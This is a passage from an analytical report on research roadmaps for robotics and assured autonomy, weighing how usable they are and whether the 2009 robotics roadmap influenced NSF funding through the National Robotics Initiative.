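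Only some of the roadmaps cover ethics and privacy. The 2020 workshop report has sections on both, and the 2016 British review covered ethics and public trust. The 2015 defence goals include neither, the FAA left ethics out except where it affects safety, and the National Academies put both outside their scope. Farrell and colleagues included both in 2026, along with social norms and sustainability.

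Remit explains this pattern better than publication date does. A regulator has legal authority over safety and can leave wider questions to others, whereas an open workshop has no such limit. Safety and the wider questions sometimes overlap. The FAA gives the example of a pilot health monitor that works better for some ethnic groups than for others. The agency treats this as a safety problem because the monitor has to work for every pilot, but a workshop might well list it under fairness.

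Most of the agendas cover workforce issues, but not the same ones. The National Research Council said that the FAA would need technical competence in the new systems, and the FAA later hired AI specialists. Topcu and colleagues and the National Academies were more concerned with educating engineers. A training grant would address both of these needs, but not the concern Farrell and colleagues also raise about people who lose their jobs to AI.

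Energy use is a more recent subject. Farrell and colleagues warn about the power that large language models consume, and Ferreira da Silva and colleagues want benchmarks for automated laboratories to report the energy used per validated experiment.

### What makes a roadmap usable

Industry had a method for writing roadmaps long before these agendas appeared. In *Fundamentals of Technology Roadmapping* (1997), Garcia and Bray of Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, advised roadmap writers to start from a need. The writers should then choose a product, set targets for its critical requirements, identify which technologies could meet those targets and by when, and recommend which to pursue. Afterwards, outsiders should criticise the result, and the sponsor should write an implementation plan and review the roadmap regularly. Those who will allocate resources based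 on the roadmap should take part from the start.

Suppose the need is a delivery robot that can work in fog. A usable entry might set a target of failing to detect fewer than 1 in 10,000 pedestrians by 2030. It would compare options, such as adding radar, training a better camera network or keeping the robot indoors on foggy days, and list when each could be ready. If radar could meet the target by 2028 and the camera network probably could not before 2033, the sponsor would have a reason to fund radar first. The National Academies' seventh research gap, a general method for calibrating complicated statements of uncertainty, is a good research subject, but a sponsor could not tell when the work was finished.

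The best-known test of the method is in semiconductors. US chip companies published a shared roadmap from the early 1990s, which later became the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors*, last published in 2016. It gave target dimensions for each generation of chips and used colours to show whether manufacturers already had a solution, knew of one or had none. Makers of lithography machines, chemicals and test equipment could therefore work towards the same date, which mattered because a new machine is of little use without the chemicals it needs.

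The 2001 edition expected half the spacing between lines on memory chips to shrink from 130 nanometres to 22 by 2016. By then, Samsung was mass-producing memory chips at about 18 nanometres. The same edition expected processor clock speeds to rise by 21 per cent a year, from about 1.7 gigahertz to 29. Ordinary desktop processors in 2016 ran at about 4 gigahertz, so the forecast was about seven times too high. Heat had made faster clocks impractical, and manufacturers put several processor cores on each chip instead.

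Chips had been getting smaller for decades before the roadmap existed, so its accurate forecast does not prove that it caused the shrinking. Companies also used the forecast as a target, which helped to make it come true. The case still shows that a roadmap can organise suppliers around a common measure. It also shows that experts can be badly wrong about the next 15 years, which is a reason for caution about the robotics roadmap's deliverables for 20 years ahead.

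Assurance has no single measure of progress comparable to line spacing. A lower rate of missed pedestrians is of little use to an aircraft maker, and a proof that handles many variables may still not describe the real world. DARPA's programme showed that a funder can set numerical targets for several measures at once, but it had a fixed budget and competing teams. An agenda for the whole field would probably need separate targets for each use.

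Ferreira da Silva and colleagues provide the other case in which progress was measured, although they assessed their own work and call the results provisional. They found that milestones close to the abilities of AI models had advanced fastest, while those that depended on cooperation between institutions had mostly stalled. The new deadlines partly follow this pattern. Three of the five original milestones now due in the first year were already partly achieved, compared with three of the nine due in the second. Meeting the first-year deadlines would therefore be only modest evidence that the roadmap had helped.

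### A list that everyone can sign

Critics can fairly object that an agenda with room for everyone's subject sets no priorities. Workshop participants have little reason to oppose a colleague's topic if their own stays on the list, and without a budget, adding one topic doesn't displace another. The lack of cost estimates and the lack of rankings may therefore have the same cause.

Even a crude ranking would help funders choose. A funder that can afford three of the National Research Council's eight projects has 56 possible combinations, but only four if it chooses from the four projects that the committee considered most urgent and difficult. The National Academies study lists ten gaps without ranking them, which leaves 120 possible combinations of three.

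Topcu and colleagues give a reason for not ranking safety, security and privacy: the three depend on each other, so putting off work on one may undermine the others. That is a good reason to fund all three, but it does not settle how much each should get. Dependence can also suggest an order. Farrell and colleagues, for example, schedule reusable patterns for assurance cases after templates for evidence, because the patterns build on the templates.

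A better defence of broad agendas is that people cannot sensibly rank problems they do not yet understand in the same way. At Farrell and colleagues' workshop, the specialists in formal methods often lacked realistic industrial cases, and the builders often did not know what formal methods could do. A ranking made on the first day would mostly have reflected which group had more people present. Working through 11 shared cases gave each group a better basis for judging the other's problems.

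The evidence for a shared vocabulary is mixed. The National Research Council defined adaptive and nondeterministic systems for civil aviation, and within a year the Department of Defense copied the definition into its own strategy. But in 2024 the FAA still had to explain that it used "learned" and "learning" AI, rather than some experts' terms "off-line" and "on-line", because those could suggest an internet connection. Farrell and colleagues report that "explainability" and "transparency" have no universally accepted definitions.

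This defence applies best to the 2020 workshop report and the 2026 robotics roadmap, since both were attempts to bring separate communities together. It holds only if somebody later makes the choices left open in the broad document. The British review was broad too, but its sponsor had money and could choose from the list.

The 2015 defence strategy and the 2025 National Academies study are narrower lists of technical problems. They leave out much of what makes a broad agenda hard to rank, so their lack of priorities is harder to excuse. The defence group at least described its strategy as groundwork for a later roadmap. The National Research Council's study is similarly narrow, but its two groups of projects are more useful to a funder.

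Only the FAA's document and the roadmap for automated laboratories resemble working plans, and the second does not say who should do the work.

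## Whether roadmaps changed what was funded

The National Robotics Initiative, which funded US robotics research from 2011 to 2022, is the usual example of a funding program that came from a roadmap. Wright (2016), in *Congressional Briefing Marks the Fifth Anniversary of the National Robotics Initiative*, called it "a direct result" of a 2009 roadmap sponsored by the Computing Community Consortium (CCC), which later ran the assured autonomy workshops. Wright made this claim on the consortium's own blog, but dated documents from the White House, Congress and NSF make it easier to check than most.

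### From the roadmap to the first grants

In 2006 a group of senior roboticists asked the Computing Community Consortium (CCC) to support a roadmap. Henrik Christensen of Georgia Tech led the work. The group held four workshops in the summer of 2008, on manufacturing, service robots, medical robots and emerging technologies, and more than 140 people took part. *A National Roadmap for Robotics* (Christensen, 2009) reported that federal robotics programmes had been scattered across agencies with little to connect them.

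The organisers began promoting the roadmap before presenting it publicly. *Update on CCC Robotics* (McCallum, 2009) reported that by February 2009 they were taking relevant parts of it to NSF, DARPA, the National Institutes of Health and the White House science office. Two congressmen set up a robotics caucus, and Christensen presented the findings to it on 21 May, along with speakers from three robotics companies. The presidents of Georgia Tech and Carnegie Mellon University chaired a panel of academic leaders to support the roadmap.

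Robotics entered the federal budget process in July 2010, when the heads of the White House budget and science offices told agencies to support manufacturing research that would strengthen US leadership in robotics and two related fields (Orszag and Holdren, 2010). Their memo, *Science and Technology Priorities for the FY 2012 Budget*, puts robotics under economic growth and jobs and does not mention the roadmap. Two months later, Kalil and Kota (2010), also of the science office, wrote that the office had been working with agencies and researchers on ways to promote robotics.

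The budget request for fiscal year 2012 named the initiative. In March 2011, NSF's director told senators that the agency would contribute $30 million (Suresh, 2011, *The President's Fiscal Year 2012 Budget Request for the National Science Foundation*). President Obama announced the initiative at Carnegie Mellon on 24 June, and NSF published the call for proposals the same day.

The National Science Foundation's call *National Robotics Initiative (NRI)* (2011) is the best evidence for the roadmap's influence, because the wording they share is too specific to explain easily as coincidence. The call describes the roadmap as "definitive" and apparently credits it with the idea of robots as co-workers, co-protectors and co-inhabitants. It then uses nearly the same categories for its own applications, and its subtitle refers to "co-robots".

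Officials also gave the roadmap part of the credit for the initiative. In a letter published in *CISE AD Issues Letter to the Community on Robotics Initiative* (Gianchandani, 2011), Farnam Jahanian, who headed NSF's computing directorate, wrote that the initiative "is based on" the roadmap. He also mentioned a report by the president's science advisers. *Agencies Announcing First Round of NRI Awards* (Gianchandani, 2012) quotes Tom Kalil of the White House science office, who gave four reasons for the initiative: robots could meet many national needs, the technology was near a "tipping point", it was useful in education, and researchers and agency programme managers had developed a shared technical agenda.

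The White House promised up to $70 million for the initiative, but the call for proposals offered less, at $40 million to $50 million a year, as Gianchandani (2011) noted in *Robotics Research a Pillar of New $500M Advanced Manufacturing Partnership*. The first grants, made in September 2012, totalled $40 million, according to Kalil (2012). NSF already funded robotics, and without totals for the years before and after 2011, nobody can tell whether the initiative added $40 million or partly relabelled existing work.

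The roadmap therefore very probably shaped what the initiative was about. It may also have helped get robotics into the July 2010 memo, because its organisers had approached the White House science office 17 months earlier, but no public budget document seems to confirm this. The evidence that the roadmap increased total spending on robotics is weak.

The case also provides little evidence about assurance. Of the 31 projects on NSF's list of first-round awards, only two have safety in their titles. One was about detecting faults in robots, and the other about letting people and industrial robots share a workspace.

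### Evaluations of the workshops

A single success cannot show how often roadmaps work. In 2016, after holding 19 workshops in two years, the CCC surveyed computing researchers about its impact (Wright, 2016, *Computing Community Consortium Evaluation Survey*). No results seem to be public, and even favourable ones would reflect researchers' opinions rather than budgets.

The most detailed outside assessment is the National Science Foundation's *Computing Community Consortium Reverse Site Visit Review Panel Report* (2021). For the review, held in December 2019, the panel read the consortium's proposal and annual report, and heard from and questioned its leaders. It did not compare funding for subjects with and without workshops. The panel told the consortium, which was then more than 12 years old, that it still needed to find ways of assessing its success and to keep indicators of impact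 for every workshop and report.

The panel's main example of success was a 20-year roadmap for AI research, which the consortium produced in 13 months. NSF had already cited the roadmap in its call for proposals for AI research institutes. As with DARPA's citations of the defence reports, though, officials may have planned the institutes regardless of the roadmap.

The review took place seven weeks after the first assured autonomy workshop. The panel asked the consortium to weigh the costs and benefits of holding three workshops on one subject, and named this series in the request. It also found that the consortium did not plan or budget for promoting its reports to agencies and the press. That may help explain why nobody seems to have formed the working group that the 2020 report requested. The robotics organisers, by contrast, had spent months visiting agencies.

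NSF has continued to fund the consortium. *CCC Receives $5 Million NSF Award to Continue Catalyzing the Research Community* (Griffin and Hazenbush, 2024) describes a two-year grant that would include a new evaluation strategy. NSF then renewed its support for four more years. The announcement, *NSF Funds Four More Years of CCC Visioning* (Mackoul, 2026), describes planned workshops and webinars but gives no evaluation results.

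The five-year assessment of the robotics initiative, the Computing Community Consortium's *Next Generation Robotics* (2016), was not independent either. Christensen led the two workshops behind it, and at least four of its contributors, though well able to judge the research, had won first-round grants from the programme they were assessing.

No published study appears to measure how research agendas affect budgets across many cases. Economists have put more effort into estimating the social returns of public research, but their estimates still vary wildly with the method and data, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Research Agenda*.

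### Did the agencies already want the programme?

An agency that has already decided to fund a subject may ask researchers for an agenda to justify the decision. The agenda would then match the programme even if it had no effect on what was funded. The Computing Community Consortium's *CCC Overview Presentation* (2019) lists "agency requests" among the sources of the consortium's work, so this can happen.

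By Christensen's account, the robotics roadmap began with a request from researchers, and more than four years passed before the initiative appeared in a budget request. The roles of researchers and officials are harder to separate later, because Kalil credited programme managers as well as researchers with the shared agenda. By 2010 officials and roboticists were working on it together, and the public record does not show who persuaded whom.

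The assured autonomy workshops are a different kind of counterexample. Federal officials asked for them, but the proposed network of institutes seems to have found no sponsor. Officials who are interested enough to request a workshop may have no money to fund what it proposes.

The NSF panel advised the consortium to find interested agencies before each workshop. This is sensible if the aim is influence, but it makes that influence harder to measure, because the most successful agendas will then be those that already had a likely funder.

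Budgets can also affect how many agendas are written. Zhang (2026) reported that the National Academy of Sciences cut its spending on federally sponsored studies in 2025, as the administration cancelled science grants and promoted cuts at the agencies. If agencies commission fewer studies when money is short, the number of agendas and the amount of research funding will rise and fall together, even if the agendas have no influence on funding.

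### Did the authors win the grants?

Researchers tend to recommend the subjects they work on. If they then win the grants, the funded projects will match the agenda because the same people wrote the agenda and the grant proposals.

Christensen's *A Roadmap for US Robotics* names ten workshop organisers, including Christensen himself. Four of them, Allison Okamura, Jeffrey Trinkle, Maja Matarić and John Hollerbach, led projects on NSF's first list of awards. That number looks high, because the agencies funded 61 of more than 700 proposals, about 9 per cent. If each organiser had submitted one proposal with a 9 per cent chance of being funded, the probability of four or more successes would have been about 1 in 100.

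But the organisers were prominent researchers, who usually win grants more often than average. If each of the ten had a 30 per cent chance, four or more would succeed about a third of the time, so the figures are not evidence of favouritism.

People other than the organisers led the remaining 27 projects on the list, so the organisers' own grants cannot explain most of the match in subjects. Grants to the other 130 or so workshop participants might explain more of it, but checking that would require the full list of names. Applicants also adapt their proposals to the call, so the roadmap's match with the call is better evidence of influence than its match with the funded projects.

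Roadmap authors can also gain influence after the grants. Thompson Grants' *National Robotics Initiative*, an entry in a funding database, lists Trinkle as an NSF contact for the programme. NSF also paid for an update of the roadmap, according to a copy of the award record on Grantome. Any study of the later calls would have to account for the programme funding its own agenda by then.

### Did outside events matter more?

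Wars, accidents and commercial advances can change budgets faster than a report can. DARPA exists partly because the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957.

The Fukushima nuclear disaster, which followed the earthquake in Japan on 11 March 2011, cannot have prompted the robotics initiative, though it may have helped to publicise it. Christensen mentioned American robots in Japan when the initiative began three months later, but the money was already in the budget request. A House committee held a hearing on that request on the day of the earthquake, and its briefing paper, reproduced in the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *An Overview of the Fiscal Year 2012 Budget Proposal* (2011), lists $40 million for next-generation robotics at NSF.

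The weak economy is a better explanation for why the White House wanted to spend money on robotics in 2010. Unemployment was above 9 per cent, the 2010 memo presented robotics as a way to create jobs, and the initiative was part of a $500 million plan to revive American manufacturing. Another reason was that better processors and sensors were making robots more useful. But faster machines for fenced-off production lines, for example, would also have helped manufacturers, and the roadmap helps explain why the White House chose robots that work beside people instead.

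Events may help determine whether and when money is available, while an agenda that is ready at the right moment can influence how an agency spends it. On this view, the robotics organisers were partly lucky, but they also had a finished document to offer when the White House looked for ideas.

### One manager or many agencies

How an agency decides what to fund also matters. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021) describes the freedom DARPA gives its programme managers. DARPA managers create new programmes, whereas NSF managers generally inherit existing ones. DARPA managers can also choose whether to use outside reviewers, while NSF managers must use peer review and rely mainly on the reviewers' rankings. DARPA has about 100 managers and had a budget of $3.5 billion in fiscal year 2021, an average of about $35 million per manager.

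To fund an idea from a report, a DARPA manager needs the agreement of an office director and the agency's director. In 2015 Congress repealed the requirement that DARPA submit a strategic plan every two years. A manager can take one idea from an agenda and ignore the rest, which is roughly what happened with Neema's programme and the defence reports.

A national initiative needs many more people to agree, and the robotics initiative involved four agencies, the White House and Congress. Orszag and Holdren warned in their 2010 memo that agencies too often join such partnerships only because none can fit the cost into its own budget. In the 1990s the National Academies found that earlier bodies for coordinating federal research had achieved little because the agencies, the White House budget office and congressional committees resisted them.

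Suppose a programme needs six approvals and each has a 70 per cent chance. If the decisions are independent, the chance of getting all six is 0.7<sup>6</sup>, or about 12 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for a programme that needs only two. Even if a better agenda raised each of the six chances to 80 per cent, the chance of getting all six would be only 26 per cent. A mediocre agenda that appeals to one DARPA manager could therefore be more likely to get funded than an excellent one that needs a national coalition.

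In practice, approvals are not independent, because one powerful supporter can secure several at once. Kalil seems to have done this for robotics. The Computing Community Consortium (2017) credits him with supporting and advocating for the initiative. The public record shows no comparable White House supporter for the 2020 workshop report. The British foundation did not need one, because it could commission a review and fund the programme itself.

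DARPA can fund work quickly, but its managers usually stay for three to five years, and it typically funds a project for about as long. Some people worry that this turnover leads DARPA to repeat earlier work. The robotics initiative took more than three years from the caucus briefing to its first grants, but then lasted a decade. An agenda for assurance might therefore need both DARPA to develop methods and a civilian agency to maintain test sites and benchmarks.

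### Public and private money

Public assurance programmes are much smaller than company spending on autonomy. NSF planned to spend $20 million over two years on Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on its robotaxi company, Cruise, between 2016 and the end of 2024, when it stopped funding the robotaxis. That averages over $1 billion a year, more than 100 times the $10 million a year NSF planned.

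The comparison is imperfect because Cruise's spending covered cars, staff and operations as well as research. Some of it paid for safety evidence, but companies seldom report that amount separately, so nobody knows the ratio of public to private spending on assurance itself.

Low public spending on research does not fully explain the gap. The Federation of American Scientists puts federal research and development at nearly $150 billion a year. It says companies, states and foundations spend four times as much, although its figure for them, $937 billion, is more than six times as much. By either ratio, the imbalance across all research is far smaller than the one between NSF's programme and Cruise. The programme's $10 million a year was about one fifteen-thousandth of the federal total.

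The public money behind a research agenda therefore cannot cover the assurance of commercial products. It can do more if it is spent on things that companies have little reason to provide for each other, such as public benchmarks, independent test sites and methods that a regulator can check without the manufacturer's help.

Regulation may also move more money than grants. If a regulator required a company with an annual budget of $1 billion to spend 2 per cent of it on independent safety evidence, that company alone would spend $20 million a year, twice the annual budget of the NSF programme. If an agenda led a regulator to ask for better evidence, it could have a large effect that would not appear in any research budget.

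### Data that would settle the question

A proper test would cover many agendas, including those that nobody remembers, and would need several kinds of record.

| Record | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Internal budget papers, with dates | Whether officials had chosen the programme before the agenda appeared |
| Who requested and paid for each agenda | Whether agencies were looking for support for existing plans |
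| The text of calls issued before and after the agenda | Whether citations, unusual goals or particular wording entered the calls |
| Lists of all workshop participants, matched with award records | Whether participants won more than equally successful researchers who did not attend |
| Spending on each subject over about ten years | Whether money was new or agencies had relabelled it |
| The same records for similar subjects without an agenda | What would probably have happened anyway |

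The comparison group in the last row matters most. Suppose average annual spending rises from $10 million to $16 million on subjects with an agenda, and from $10 million to $14 million on similar subjects without one. The agendas could account for about $2 million of the $6 million increase, but a study without the comparison group might credit them with all of it.

Even this estimate would be too high if researchers mostly write agendas for subjects that are already becoming popular. Comparing workshop proposals that the CCC only just accepted with those it only just rejected would help avoid this problem. The two groups should be similar, so a difference in later funding would be fairly good evidence that the workshops had an effect.

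A study of this consortium alone would probably have too few cases to detect anything but a very large effect. Suppose 30 per cent of the rejected subjects and 50 per cent of the accepted ones get a federal programme within five years. A study would need about 93 proposals in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. At 19 workshops every two years, the consortium would take almost ten years to hold 93, and only some of those would have been narrowly accepted.

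A researcher who obtained the list of workshop participants could start by matching it against NSF's robotics grants, since the agency's old calls and award records are public. The internal budget papers from before July 2010 would be harder to get, but they are the most likely to show whether the roadmap changed anyone's mind.
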